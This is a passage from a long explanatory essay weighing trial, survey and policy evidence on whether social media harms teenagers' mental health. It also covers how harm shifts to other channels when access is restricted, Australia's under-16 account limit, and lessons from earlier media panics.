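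Substitution changes what the estimates mean, just as the effect of a violent film depends on the activity it replaces. The gain from leaving Instagram is the harm of 20 minutes on Instagram minus the harm of 20 minutes on whatever people used instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour a day on Instagram lowers mood by 0.3 SD compared with an hour offline. If people who leave Instagram spend that hour on an equally harmful app, their mood will not improve.

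- If an hour on TikTok does the same damage, switching 20 minutes from one to the other changes mood by ⅓ × (0.3 − 0.3) = 0.
- If an hour on TikTok lowers mood by only 0.2 SD, the gain is ⅓ × (0.3 − 0.2) ≈ 0.03 SD.
- If people spent the 20 minutes offline, the gain would be ⅓ × 0.3 = 0.1 SD.

A trial could therefore find no effect even if both apps were harmful. If TikTok were worse than Instagram, switching to it would lower people's mood. The 0.041 SD estimate is the right kind of figure for someone thinking of deleting one app, but a poor guide to the effect of leaving social media altogether. That effect isn't necessarily larger, because social media could be better for some people than what they would do offline.

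### Trials that limit all social media

Smaller trials have asked people to cut down on several platforms at once, which should reduce substitution. Haidt and Rausch rely on a meta-analysis of 32 such trials with 5,544 participants, in which restriction reduced depression by 0.19 SD and anxiety by 0.28 SD and raised well-being by 0.22 SD. Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088 SD, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Other researchers reanalysed his data and found that trials shorter than a week made people feel worse by 0.175 SD, while longer ones made them feel better by 0.156 SD. Haidt and Rausch interpret the early dip as withdrawal. However, *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a review which found that giving up the platforms entirely made people feel neither better nor worse.

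Reviewers disagree partly because they include different trials and outcomes. Small trials also tend to overstate effects, because journals are more likely to publish the ones that find something, as probably happened with laboratory studies of violent games. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials of quitting for at least a week, none with more than 2,000 people. Their average effect was 0.11 SD, almost twice the Facebook result. This doesn't prove that the smaller trials overstated the effect, because some of them removed more than one app.

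The size of the effect matters because Haidt and Rausch use it to estimate effects on a whole population. Their well-being scale has a mean of 51 and an SD of 7, and a score below 41 indicates probable depression. On a bell curve, 7.7% of people score below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 SD, 5.0% would score below 41, so probable depression would fall by about a third. With the Facebook estimate of 0.060 SD, the share would be 6.8%, a fall of about a ninth. Both calculations assume that everyone benefits equally and that a gain measured after a few weeks lasts.

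Many people who agree to cut down on social media do not manage it. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on four experiments with more than 870 young adults, in which a limit of 30 or 60 minutes a day brought no improvement in mental health. In the first three, participants began at nearly three hours a day, and only 10% of the 346 people in the limited groups who provided later data stayed under 30 minutes, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* (2026). These experiments are good evidence that telling young adults to use their phones less does little for them, but weak evidence about what would happen if they did use them less.

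### One person or a whole generation

Felton thinks that even a perfect trial of this kind would not answer the question Haidt and Rausch ask about the 2010s. Their claim is about teenagers who joined social media together and used it for years. The trials mostly study people who, after years of use, stop for a few weeks while their friends keep using it.

Joining and quitting social media can have different effects because habits may outlast their cause. Felton imagines a girl, Alice, who learned from social media to compare herself constantly with others. Three weeks away may not undo the habit. No trial has randomly assigned teenagers to join, and to run one, researchers would have to encourage some of them to stay off longer. The nearest evidence concerns age at first use. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports research suggesting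 that this age, along with parents and schools, may matter as much as restrictions on access. Families who delay probably differ from others in many ways, so selection is again a problem for these comparisons.

A numerical example shows the difference between a local and a global effect. Suppose Alice's distress score would be 50 if nobody at her school used social media. Her own use adds one point, and her schoolmates' use adds four.

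| Who uses social media (invented) | Alice's distress score |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 55 |
| Everyone except Alice | 54 |
| Nobody | 50 |

In Felton's notation, Y is the outcome that would occur under a given arrangement. The two effects of quitting are

local effect = Y(only Alice quits) − Y(nobody quits) = 54 − 55 = −1

global effect = Y(everyone quits) − Y(nobody quits) = 50 − 55 = −5

and researchers would average each over all the pupils. A trial that asked one pupil in each school to quit would correctly find a one-point gain and miss the other four. If being the only one offline also made Alice lonely enough to add two points, her score would rise to 56 when she quit alone. The trial would then conclude that quitting is harmful, although the whole school would be better off without social media.

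Felton describes several ways this could happen. Alice's friends may show her posts that upset her, pass on their own low mood or arrange everything online without her. News organisations may also publish more alarming stories because such stories spread on social media. Haidt and Rausch add that teenagers now spend much less time together in person, which affects even those without accounts.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found experimental evidence that people feel trapped in this way. They asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for a month. The answers averaged $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When most other students on campus would give up the apps too, the average fell below zero, so students would on average have paid for it to happen. This shows that the value of using an app depends on who else uses it. It does not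 show that the app makes people depressed, since students may dislike it for other reasons, such as the time it wastes.

A global effect can also be smaller than a local one. When a pupil leaves an app, for example, bullies may turn to a classmate instead. Widespread use can also push companies to remove harmful content, which would benefit everyone. Felton's argument therefore shows that small effects in trials are weak evidence against Haidt and Rausch's claim about the 2010s. It doesn't provide evidence for the claim, and Felton says he doesn't endorse it wholesale.

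### What could count against a global effect

A claimed effect that no trial could find would be impossible to refute. Felton's argument, however, implies at least one testable prediction, which is that studies of whole groups should find larger effects per person than similar studies of individuals.

Facebook's arrival at colleges is an early test. The campus-wide effect of 0.085 SD is about 40% larger than the 0.060 SD gain that individual adults got from leaving Facebook. This fits the prediction, but the two studies differ in so many ways that the gap could have another cause. If individual effects were a fifth of group effects, as in Alice's school, the campus-wide effect should have been about 0.3 SD. The comparison therefore gives some support to a moderate difference between individual and group effects, and none to a very large one. The campus-wide effect is less than a quarter of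 the 0.37 SD decline among young Americans, although later platforms may have had larger effects.

If the harm spreads through peers, teenagers who don't use social media should also have become more depressed, especially in schools where nearly everyone else joined. If their mental health stayed the same while that of users declined, that would be evidence against large spillovers. This is hard to test with the main American survey of school pupils, because its data do not identify which pupils attend the same school. Non-users also became a smaller and probably more unusual group as social media spread.

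If social media harms teenagers' mental health, places where they took it up later, or less, should show a later or smaller decline, after allowing for other differences. National age limits, such as Australia's, let researchers test the reverse, whether mental health improves when access is restricted.

Someone who believes in a global effect can explain away any single negative result by saying that the trial was too short, too few people complied, or friends at other schools still had accounts. These are real problems, and Felton raises most of them himself. But anyone who uses them to dismiss every negative result should also discount the positive ones, because short trials with poor compliance are no more reliable when the result is a benefit. It would help if both sides said in advance how large an effect they expect.

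### Trials of whole groups

One trial has compared quitting social media alone with quitting together. Researchers from Princeton University and the Indonesian polling firm SMRC recruited 1,502 adults in 30 provincial capitals, all of whom used social media almost every day. They asked 399 people to block five platforms for a month, and another 701 to do so together with any willing adults in their household (SMRC, *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental*, 2026). The remaining 402 carried on as usual, as a control group. Yaputra's *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health* (2026) reports that both quitting groups improved compared with the control group.

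Felton considers the trial suggestive evidence that larger interventions have larger effects per person. Only about a third of the other household members complied, so the effect could be bigger if whole households did. But households differ from schools. Four in five participants were born before 1997, while the influence that worries Haidt and Rausch comes mainly from other teenagers.

A British trial comes closer to testing the claim. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), the study's public registration, describes a plan to recruit about 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, in 30 to 36 school year groups. Half of the year groups will install an app that limits social media and web browsers to a total of one hour a day and blocks them from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. The other half will install the same app, set only to record their use. After six weeks the researchers will compare the two halves on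 anxiety, the main outcome, and on depression and well-being. Amy Orben, whose work is central to the sceptical side, is one of the trial's leaders. The trial runs until May 2027.

Allocating year groups instead of pupils means that most of a pupil's classmates will face the same limit. Limiting browsers as well as apps also closes one obvious escape route, though pupils can still turn to games or television. The cost is precision, because pupils in the same year group tend to resemble one another. The effective sample size is

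number of pupils ÷ (1 + (pupils per group − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation in anxiety that lies between groups. With about 136 pupils in each group and an assumed ρ of 0.02, 4,500 pupils give as much information as about 1,200 unrelated people. The margin of error would be about ±0.11 SD, although adjusting for pupils' initial scores would narrow it. The trial should therefore detect an effect of 0.2 SD, but could easily miss one as small as the Facebook estimate.

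The trial has no group of pupils who cut down alone, so it can't directly measure the difference between local and global effects. Researchers would have to compare its result with those of other trials, whose participants and limits differ. Each school will contain year groups with and without the limit, so pupils under the limit will still mix with friends and siblings who have none. If the harm spreads between them, the measured effect would be smaller. Like most earlier trials, it tests the effect of using social media less for a few weeks, not of going years without ever joining.

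A much wider trial will do little to settle this point. *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a study of the effects of reducing screen time for two weeks, with more than 8,000 expected participants in 23 countries. The study should show whether individual effects vary with a country's income, inequality and strength of democracy.

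### Direct harms and average mood

Haidt and Rausch separate direct harms, such as cyberbullying and sextortion, from indirect harms, such as gradually increasing depression. Sextortion means threatening to publish someone's intimate images unless they pay or send more. In 2022 Snapchat was receiving about 10,000 sextortion reports a month, which an employee thought were a small fraction of the cases. In a survey by Arturo Béjar, who worked for Instagram and later became a whistleblower, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days.

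These harms need a different kind of evidence. We can know that extortion distressed its victim without a randomised trial, whereas a depressed teenager cannot know how she would feel without Instagram. Averages are also a poor way to look for direct harm. If a million of the 39 million American teenagers on social media suffered sextortion in a year, and each were left 0.5 SD worse off, the average would fall by 0.5 × 1/39 ≈ 0.013 SD, too little for any of the trials to detect.

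Conversely, a platform could lower everyone's mood slightly without anyone being blackmailed. So even if Ferguson and Orben are right that average effects are negligible, the platforms could still be unsafe, and reports of sextortion do not show that social media caused the rise in depression.

Haidt and Rausch estimate that more than ten million American teenagers a year suffer some kind of harm on social media. This count of direct harms includes some displaced harm, which would have happened elsewhere without social media. The displaced share is probably low for sextortion, because a stranger in another country would otherwise have had little chance of obtaining a teenager's pictures. It is presumably higher for unwanted sexual advances, since some of the senders could have made them at school or in the street.

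Haidt and Rausch also cite reports from teenagers, parents, teachers and company employees. In one American survey, a quarter of girls said that social media harms their mental health, but 74% of teenagers said that it makes them feel more connected to their friends' lives. Haidt and Rausch answer that benefits are irrelevant to whether a product is safe, as they would be for alcohol. That is reasonable when the question is whether the product injures some users, but a restriction removes the benefits along with the harms, so both matter to its net effect. Parents' reports are better evidence than a newspaper scare, because parents can see their own children change. But other things in the children's lives were changing at the same time, and most parents had no similar child without a phone for comparison.

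Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, in which the more probable account wins. They argue that wrongly restricting social media would do little harm, since children would only have to wait until about 16 for an account, while wrongly leaving it unrestricted would let it damage the mental health of millions. For direct harms like sextortion, the evidence easily meets the civil standard. For average mood, the trials make it more likely than not that quitting has a small benefit, at least for adults, but the evidence for a large effect on a whole generation is still mostly indirect. Critics who think restrictions would do little good need stronger evidence than statistically insignificant trial results, as do defenders of video games. The claim that waiting would do little harm also needs evidence, because it depends on what teenagers would do instead and whether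 the people who harm them online would find them elsewhere.

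## Following harm to other channels when access is restricted

The benefit of making children wait for a social media account depends on how much of the harm would happen elsewhere instead. When a government, school or company closes a channel, some of the harm stops and some may move to other channels. Counting both gives an estimate of the displacement share, the fraction of the closed channel's harm that moves. In the invented town, there are 1,100 cases a year, 400 of them through the technology. If the council bans the technology, everyone obeys and the total settles at 1,000, then 100 cases have stopped and 300 have moved, a displacement share of 75%.

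Closing a channel may not undo the effect of opening it, just as quitting social media may not reverse the effect of joining. Someone who started committing fraud because of email may continue by telephone, so banning email would prevent less harm than email added. Older channels may also have declined, in which case harm that moved online could not move back to them. An estimate based on restricting access therefore describes what a ban would do now, which is what a government considering one wants to know.

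### Close and distant substitutes

How much harm moves to other channels depends on how good the alternatives are. *Step 49* of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide for crime analysts gives an example from car theft. From 1970 all new cars sold in Britain had to have steering-column locks. New cars fell from 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft stayed about the same because thieves turned to older cars without locks. Over a longer period the locks seem to have reduced thefts for temporary use, presumably because fewer cars without them remained on the road.

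Germany's helmet laws from 1980 made it easy to spot anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse and rode off without a helmet. Motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 50,000 in 1986. Car thefts rose from about 64,000 to 70,000, while bicycle thefts rose until 1983 and then fell below their 1980 level. If car thefts would otherwise have stayed level, and every extra one was a displaced motorcycle theft, then car theft replaced only about 6,000 of the 100,000 motorcycle thefts that no longer happened. Cars are harder to break into and start, and bicycles are less fun, so the young men who stole most of the motorcycles had no good substitute.

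In both cases the police already counted the crimes that thieves might turn to. The Center advises analysts to work out the most likely forms of displacement before a restriction begins, because they will need earlier counts to compare with later ones.

### The weighted displacement quotient

In 2003 the criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed a measure of how much crime moves into the surrounding area. It compares a target area A, where the restriction applies, with a neighbouring area B, where crime might go, and a control area C, which the restriction should not affect. With 0 for the count before the restriction and 1 for the count after it, the weighted displacement quotient is

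(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The second bracket is the change in the target area relative to the control area, and the first is the same change for the neighbouring area. Suppose, with invented figures, that offences in A fall from 100 to 70, offences in B rise from 80 to 88 and offences in C stay at 1,000. Then

(0.088 − 0.080) ÷ (0.070 − 0.100) = 0.008 ÷ (−0.030) = −0.27.

Offences fell by 30 in area A and rose by 8 in neighbouring area B, so about a quarter of the fall was displaced. The two areas together still have 22 fewer offences.

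| Quotient | What happened next door |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Crime fell there too |
| 0 | Nothing changed |
| Between −1 and 0 | Crime rose, by less than it fell in the target area |
| −1 | Crime rose by as much as it fell in the target area |
| Below −1 | Crime rose by more than it fell in the target area |

These readings apply only if crime in the target area fell relative to the control area. Criminologists call a fall in both places a diffusion of benefits.

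Dividing by C removes changes that happened everywhere. If offences in C had risen from 1,000 to 1,100, the 10% rise in B would have matched the general trend, and the quotient would be zero. The control area itself must not receive displaced crime. If the eight offences had moved to C instead of B, the quotient would be +0.02, which looks like a slight benefit to the neighbours. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives a similar warning about victims. If thieves in a shopping centre switch from stealing the handbags of women over 60 to stealing those of women in their fifties, an analyst who uses the younger women as the control group will overstate the effect of the prevention.

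Small numbers are a more common problem. A count of about 80 offences varies by around nine from year to year through chance alone, so a rise of eight is weak evidence that any offences moved. The quotient is also unstable when the restriction has little effect. If A falls from 100 to 99 and B rises from 80 to 82, the quotient is −2, as if the restriction had pushed two offences into B for every one it prevented in A. That result rests on changes totalling only three offences.

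### How often crime moves

In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier, such as locks, lighting and cameras. In 574 separate checks for displacement or its opposite, crime moved in 26% and benefits spread in 27%. Only 13 studies had enough data to compare the crime that moved nearby with the fall in the target area, and the amount that moved was usually smaller.

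Later reviews of police work concentrated on small areas mostly agree that, on average, it does not increase crime nearby. In 2011 Bowers, Johnson and their colleagues found no significant change in crime in the surrounding areas on average, though the results leaned slightly towards a reduction. In 2019 Anthony Braga and his colleagues reviewed 65 studies of policing at crime "hot spots" and found that small benefits spread to nearby streets.

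In Bogotá, Christopher Blattman and his colleagues randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to receive more police time, better lighting and rubbish collection, both, or neither. Property crime seemed to move to neighbouring streets, and the researchers could rule out a fall in total crime citywide of more than about 2% to 3%. They found some evidence that murders and rapes fell. Most earlier studies covered far fewer streets and could easily have missed small increases in crime spread over many other streets.

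EUCPN's *Mythbuster* explains why offenders often give up instead of moving. Many thefts depend on an easy opportunity, and a thief who knows one neighbourhood must spend time learning another. Organised groups such as human traffickers, however, have the money and contacts to move, even to another country. The reasons for giving up apply poorly online, where an offender can switch to a similar app in seconds. But an offender who loses an account with thousands of followers has to build a new audience. The average from street studies is therefore a doubtful guide to what happens when a government closes an online channel.

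### Britain's gas supply

The change in Britain's domestic gas supply is strong evidence that closing one channel can reduce total harm even when others remain open. During the 1960s and 1970s, suppliers replaced the poisonous gas in homes with a far less toxic kind, which removed a common method of suicide. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew found that total suicides in England and Wales fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. Suicides were rising in most other European countries during that period.

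If everyone prevented from using one method had turned to another, the total number of suicides would not have fallen. Some may have done so, but far too few to cancel the gain. A suicidal crisis often passes, so a delay can save a life. Clarke and Mayhew considered other explanations for the fall, such as better medical care, but none fitted its size and timing, and rising unemployment in the later years would lead one to expect more suicides.

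The change of gas supply was an unusually good test. It reached nearly every home, and residents could not get the old gas back.

### Asking about both channels

Where nobody has closed a channel, surveys can ask the same people about harm through both the new channel and the old one. Dan Olweus, a Norwegian psychologist and pioneer of bullying research, did this with about 450,000 American pupils and a smaller group in Oslo. About 18% of the Americans had been verbally bullied in person and 4% to 5% online. Around nine in ten of those bullied online had also been bullied in person. Olweus concluded in 2012 that online bullying had created few new victims, and he found no rise in online bullying over the survey years.

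Andrew Przybylski and Lucy Bowes reached a similar result in 2017 with a survey of more than 110,000 English 15-year-olds. About 30% reported regular bullying.

| Regular bullying in the English survey | Number of pupils |
|---|---|
| In person only | 29,302 |
| Both in person and online | 3,655 |
| Online only | 406 |

Of the 4,061 pupils bullied online, 90% were also bullied in person. In-person bullying explained about 5% of the variation in well-being between pupils, compared with about 0.1% for online bullying.

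The 406 pupils in the bottom row are the most likely to be new victims, although some might have been bullied at school if their bullies had not had phones. For the 3,655 in the middle row, the survey can't distinguish new harm from displaced harm. Suppose a boy suffered ten incidents a term at school before his classmates had phones, and now suffers five a term online. The online incidents are displaced if the incidents at school have fallen to five, and new if there are still ten. He would tick both boxes in either case.

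Overlap in a survey is therefore good evidence about whether there are new victims, but poor evidence about whether there is new harm. Measuring new harm requires tracking the total number of incidents over time, or comparing it with the number in places where fewer pupils have phones. Olweus's finding that online bullying didn't rise is closer to such a measure, but his surveys began when many pupils were already online.

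### Online crime and the fall in property crime

Settling the dispute about whether offenders moved online as burglary and theft declined also requires totals. Stefano Caneppele and Marcelo Aebi argued in *Crime Drop or Police Recording Flop?* that the fall in recorded property crime in Europe partly reflects crimes the police don't count. People spend more of their lives online, offenders follow them, and victims seldom report online fraud. On this view, much of the fall would disappear if the totals included online crime and offences that mix online and offline methods. Farrell and Birks's timing argument counts against this only for the early years of the fall.

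The household crime survey for England and Wales gives a rough upper limit on displacement. It recorded about 19 million offences in 1995, not counting fraud or computer misuse. In the year to March 2016, the first with a full annual estimate of those two, it recorded about 5.8 million cases of them and 6.3 million other offences. The other offences had fallen by nearly 13 million, so even if all the fraud and computer misuse in 2016 had been displaced from them, it would account for less than half of the fall. Some of that fraud also did not involve the internet. The true drop in total crime was larger than these figures suggest, because people also suffered fraud in 1995 and the survey left it out.

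This calculation treats every offence as equal, though one online fraud may cost its victim far more than a stolen bicycle would. The survey also covers only households, so it misses fraud against businesses. Caneppele and Aebi are right that the older statistics exaggerated the improvement, but the larger claim that crime mostly moved is hard to reconcile with these totals.

### Australia's account limit

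On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to require major social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The law covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, and fines companies that fail to take "reasonable steps". Children and parents face no penalty, and children may still watch videos without logging in. Messaging services and most online games are exempt, so children who leave the covered platforms can easily move to those.

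eSafety, the government's online safety regulator, surveyed children and one parent of each child just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. Its report, *Early days, early insights* (2026), covers the 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered both surveys.

| Share of children (eSafety) | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
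| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online video games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Used Pinterest (not restricted) | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Used BeReal (not restricted) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Used Reddit (restricted) | 6.1% | 9.4% |

Account-holding fell by about a fifth, but most children who lost all their accounts kept using the platforms. About 13% of all the children went from having an account to having none, including about 10% who still used a restricted platform and 3% who had stopped. The main reason for keeping an account, given by half of the remaining account-holders, was that the platform had not asked for the child's age. Over a third had an account that listed them as 16 or older. Only 7% had used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else.

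The details of the surveys don't fit displacement of time very well, although messaging and gaming grew and eSafety calls this an early signal of "redistribution". Girls messaged more often but used social media as often as before, while boys used social media less often without a matching rise in messaging. If messaging had replaced time on social media, it should have risen among the children who cut down. Reddit also grew, although it is itself a restricted platform. The children were a few months older at the second survey and had begun a new school year, when some start secondary school and many make new friends. eSafety had no comparison group of children unaffected by the law, and it says the shifts may be ordinary fluctuation.

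None of these figures measure whether harm moved to other channels. The three-month survey covered excessive use and general well-being, which barely changed, but left bullying, sexual approaches and most other online harms to the next survey. A rise in messaging would matter to whether bullying was displaced only if bullies moved to messaging too.

### The cut-off at age 16

In *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (*The BMJ*, 2026), Barnes, Hall and colleagues compared teenagers on either side of the age limit, using a method called regression discontinuity. Teenagers a few months below 16 and a few months above it are alike in most ways, but the law restricts only the younger ones. The researchers fitted one line relating age to social media use below 16 and another above it. Any jump between the lines at 16 would be the effect of the law.

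The researchers found no clear jump in daily use at age 16. The estimated gap was about five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83 points, which includes a large drop, a large rise or no change. They had planned the study to detect a gap of 45 points, but only 87 of the 408 teenagers they followed were close enough to 16 to count in this estimate. The estimate for daily time was also uncertain.

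The raw figures are compatible with a real effect. The share of 14- and 15-year-olds who used social media every day fell from 78% to 69%, while among those aged 16 and over it rose from 80% to 89%. A difference-in-differences calculation gives −9 − 9 = −18 percentage points. This assumes that daily use would have changed by the same amount in both age groups without the law, and the study included only about 100 older teenagers. Still, the estimate is a reason to treat the study as inconclusive, as Barnes and colleagues do, rather than as proof that the law did nothing.

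Even a larger study of this kind would measure only the effect near the age cut-off. Pupils aged 15 and 16 often share classrooms and friends. If the younger ones left a platform and the older ones then lost interest in it, use would fall on both sides of the cut-off, and the jump there would understate the change.

Barnes and colleagues also asked teenagers how their habits had changed since the law began. In every age group, including those aged 16 and over, whom the law doesn't cover, more teenagers reported spending extra time on messaging than reported spending less. Gaming and use of unrestricted platforms showed no clear shift. More teenagers reported going outdoors more than reported going out less, and more reported cutting down on AI companions than reported using them more. The teenagers were relying on memory, and the oldest group reported the same shifts, so the answers can't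 show what the law caused.

### Later surveys

Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8% had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger teenagers would otherwise have used the platforms as much as the older ones, the share who complied is 1 − 63.8/87.1, or about 27%. But use rises with age, and using the 16-year-olds' rate of 81% instead gives 21%. The same formula applied to eSafety's before-and-after figures gives 1 − 81.5/85.9, or about 5%, though those figures cover a younger group and a longer period of use.

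Bursztyn and colleagues expected compliance to fall because teenagers said, on average, that they would stop only if about two-thirds of their peers did. Teenagers who complied reported less pressure to check their phones, but they were also more bored and found it harder to keep up with friends. A later version of the paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), reports that compliance had dropped from about 25% to about 5% two months after the first survey.

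A survey from July 2026 is consistent with these findings. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15, of whom 57 had lost an account and 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The study is small, and like the others it measures use, not harm.

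eSafety's timetable includes a six-month survey in June and July 2026, with others at the end of 2026 and 2027. In late October, EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) was still reporting the three-month figures. Barnes and colleagues planned to return to their teenagers in December.

### Why a weak limit tests neither harm nor displacement

While nearly all the children are still using the platforms, the results of the Australian law can't show that social media was harmless or that no harm was displaced. An opponent of the law may still draw the first conclusion if teenagers' mental health doesn't improve, and a supporter may draw the second if bullying doesn't rise on messaging apps. Luke Wolfenden, one of the researchers on the *BMJ* study, makes the first step of this argument in the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media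 age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds*, saying that teenagers' use is unlikely to change much where they can still access the platforms.

In a hypothetical city, suppose children suffer 1,000 cases of harassment a year on restricted platforms, and the law leads 5% of children to leave. If those children were harassed at the average rate, they would account for about 50 cases. The total would fall by 50 if none of that harassment moved to other channels, and wouldn't fall if all of it did. Chance alone would often make two years with the same underlying risk differ by 40 or 50 cases, so researchers couldn't tell from the data which had happened. If all the children left, the two outcomes would differ by 1,000 cases.

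The few who comply are probably not typical either. In the survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 81% of banned teenagers with many close friends still on the platforms had used one in the past week, compared with 37% of those with fewer. Children whose friends are elsewhere have less to lose by leaving and may have suffered less harm on the platforms. When teenagers leave but their friends stay, only their own use changes, as in the experiments that paid adults to quit.

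Stronger enforcement could make the law a better test. In June the government announced that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). It also said that platforms had removed more than five million accounts. That figure doesn't measure how many children left, because one child may have several accounts and can open another. Hutchinson's *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from October that the government planned to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. An editorial published with the *BMJ* study asks researchers to track how well platforms apply the limit and whether children move to other platforms, according to BMJ Group (2026); researchers would need the first measurement to interpret the second.

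### Britain's age checks and pilots

Britain's age checks for pornography had a larger immediate effect than Australia's account limit. Barnes and colleagues cite reductions of 30% to 50% in access to pornographic websites after the checks began. They also report that VPN subscriptions surged, in some cases by more than 1,000%. Someone in Leeds who uses a VPN may appear to be in Amsterdam, and would then be missing from a count of British visitors while still using the sites. The real fall in viewing is therefore probably smaller than the fall in recorded visits.

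In June 2026 the British government announced plans to stop social media platforms from offering their services to under-16s. It had also commissioned month-long pilots with 13- to 17-year-olds. *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), published by its technology department, DSIT, covers 309 families. The pilots tested a 15-minute daily limit on apps, a 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. curfew and the removal of chosen apps. Researchers interviewed the teenagers and their parents before and after.

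Researchers can use interviews like these to learn which restrictions families find workable and where teenagers go instead, and then decide what to count in a larger study. They can't use them to estimate how much harm a restriction prevents or moves. The pilot lasted only a month, and families who agree to take part may differ from those who would only comply with a law.

### Why displaced harm still counts

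Displaced harm is as real to its victim as new harm. Someone who loses their savings to AI-assisted fraud is no better off because the fraudster would otherwise have used the post. The displacement share shows how little a government would gain by closing one channel, but it isn't a reason to ignore the harm. The government may be able to reduce it in other ways, such as by catching offenders or helping victims protect themselves.

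Moving harm can also be worth doing. Robert Barr and Ken Pease, who distinguished benign from malign displacement in 1990, preferred the term "deflection" because protecting an intended victim is an achievement even if the offender goes elsewhere. They thought spreading crime more fairly could be better than leaving the same few people to suffer it repeatedly.

To judge whether displacement is benign or malign overall, an analyst can multiply the share of prevented harm that moves by the severity of each moved case relative to the case it replaces. The restriction reduces total damage if the result is below one. In the quotient example, 8 of 30 offences moved, so each would have to do 3.75 times as much damage as the offence it replaced to cancel the benefit. If three-quarters of the cases move, as in the town that banned the technology, each would have to be only one-third more damaging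 to cancel it.

The calculation counts damage to one person the same as damage to another, but displacement often changes who suffers. EUCPN gives the example of a campaign against pickpockets at universities, which might lead them to steal from elderly people instead. Stopping shoplifters could likewise lead to robberies of delivery vehicles, where staff are in more danger than in the shop.

The Australian survey contains a possible early sign of the malign kind. Among parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The change appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. The increase doesn't show that any child came to harm, and some parents may have assumed the law had worked. But a parent who thinks a child has left a platform is less likely to notice when something goes wrong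 there.

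## How much past media scares say about the next technology

People who oppose restrictions on social media often point out that earlier generations had similar worries about comic books and television. A media panic is widespread alarm that a new medium is harming people, usually the young, when that alarm goes beyond the evidence. Such alarm can still turn out to be right, so the earlier cases are a guide to the next technology only if someone later found out whether the harm was real.

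### The four cases side by side

| | Comic books | Television | Violent films and games | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm alleged | Delinquency | Violence and other crime | Violence by viewers and players | Teenage depression and anxiety |
| Best evidence when policy was made | Delinquents read more violent comics than other children | A British study found no rise in aggression | Laboratory experiments found short-term aggression | Students' mental health fell when Facebook reached their colleges |
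| Best evidence now | Nobody has done a better comparison | Theft rose as television reached new places | Assaults fall on film weekends, and games have a small link to aggression | Adults who quit Facebook feel slightly better |
| Was total harm measured? | No | Only for crimes that police recorded | Only for recorded crime over short periods | Only as a trend, with no comparison group |
| What the medium replaced | Nobody measured it | Radio, play, reading and some sleep | Drinking and nights out | Mostly other apps, when adults quit one platform |
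| What stays unknown | Whether comics added any delinquency | Whether television added violence in the long run | Whether small effects build up over years | What happens when a whole generation joins |

Researchers have not shown that any of these media was harmless over many years. The evidence on comics is hardly better than it was in 1954, because the public lost interest before anyone did the large studies the senators had asked for. The effects of social media are still disputed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) calls the evidence inconclusive, since surveys often find worrying associations while trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects.

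### Why the same dispute restarts

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. Many parents today would be glad to see their children put down their phones and listen to a radio play. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) starts from Preston's case to explain why such disputes keep recurring. The title refers to Sisyphus, who was condemned in Greek myth to push a boulder up a hill for ever.

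In her account, the cycle has four stages. It begins when a new medium takes up much of children's time and adults connect it with something that is already going wrong, such as delinquency in the 1950s or depression now. Politicians then take up the issue, because defending children against an industry brings good publicity, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect people, so they start again with the broad question of whether the medium as a whole harms children in general. They ask only later which children are harmed, by which content, and whether troubled children seek the medium out. Finally, a newer technology arrives before they can give governments clear advice, and everyone moves on to it.

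The cases fit this account well. The Payne Fund studies of 1933 had already examined whether the effects of films depended on a child's age, sex and past experience. During the debate over comics, Carl Rush proposed following the same children over several years, and researchers on games and social media later had to relearn why such studies mattered.

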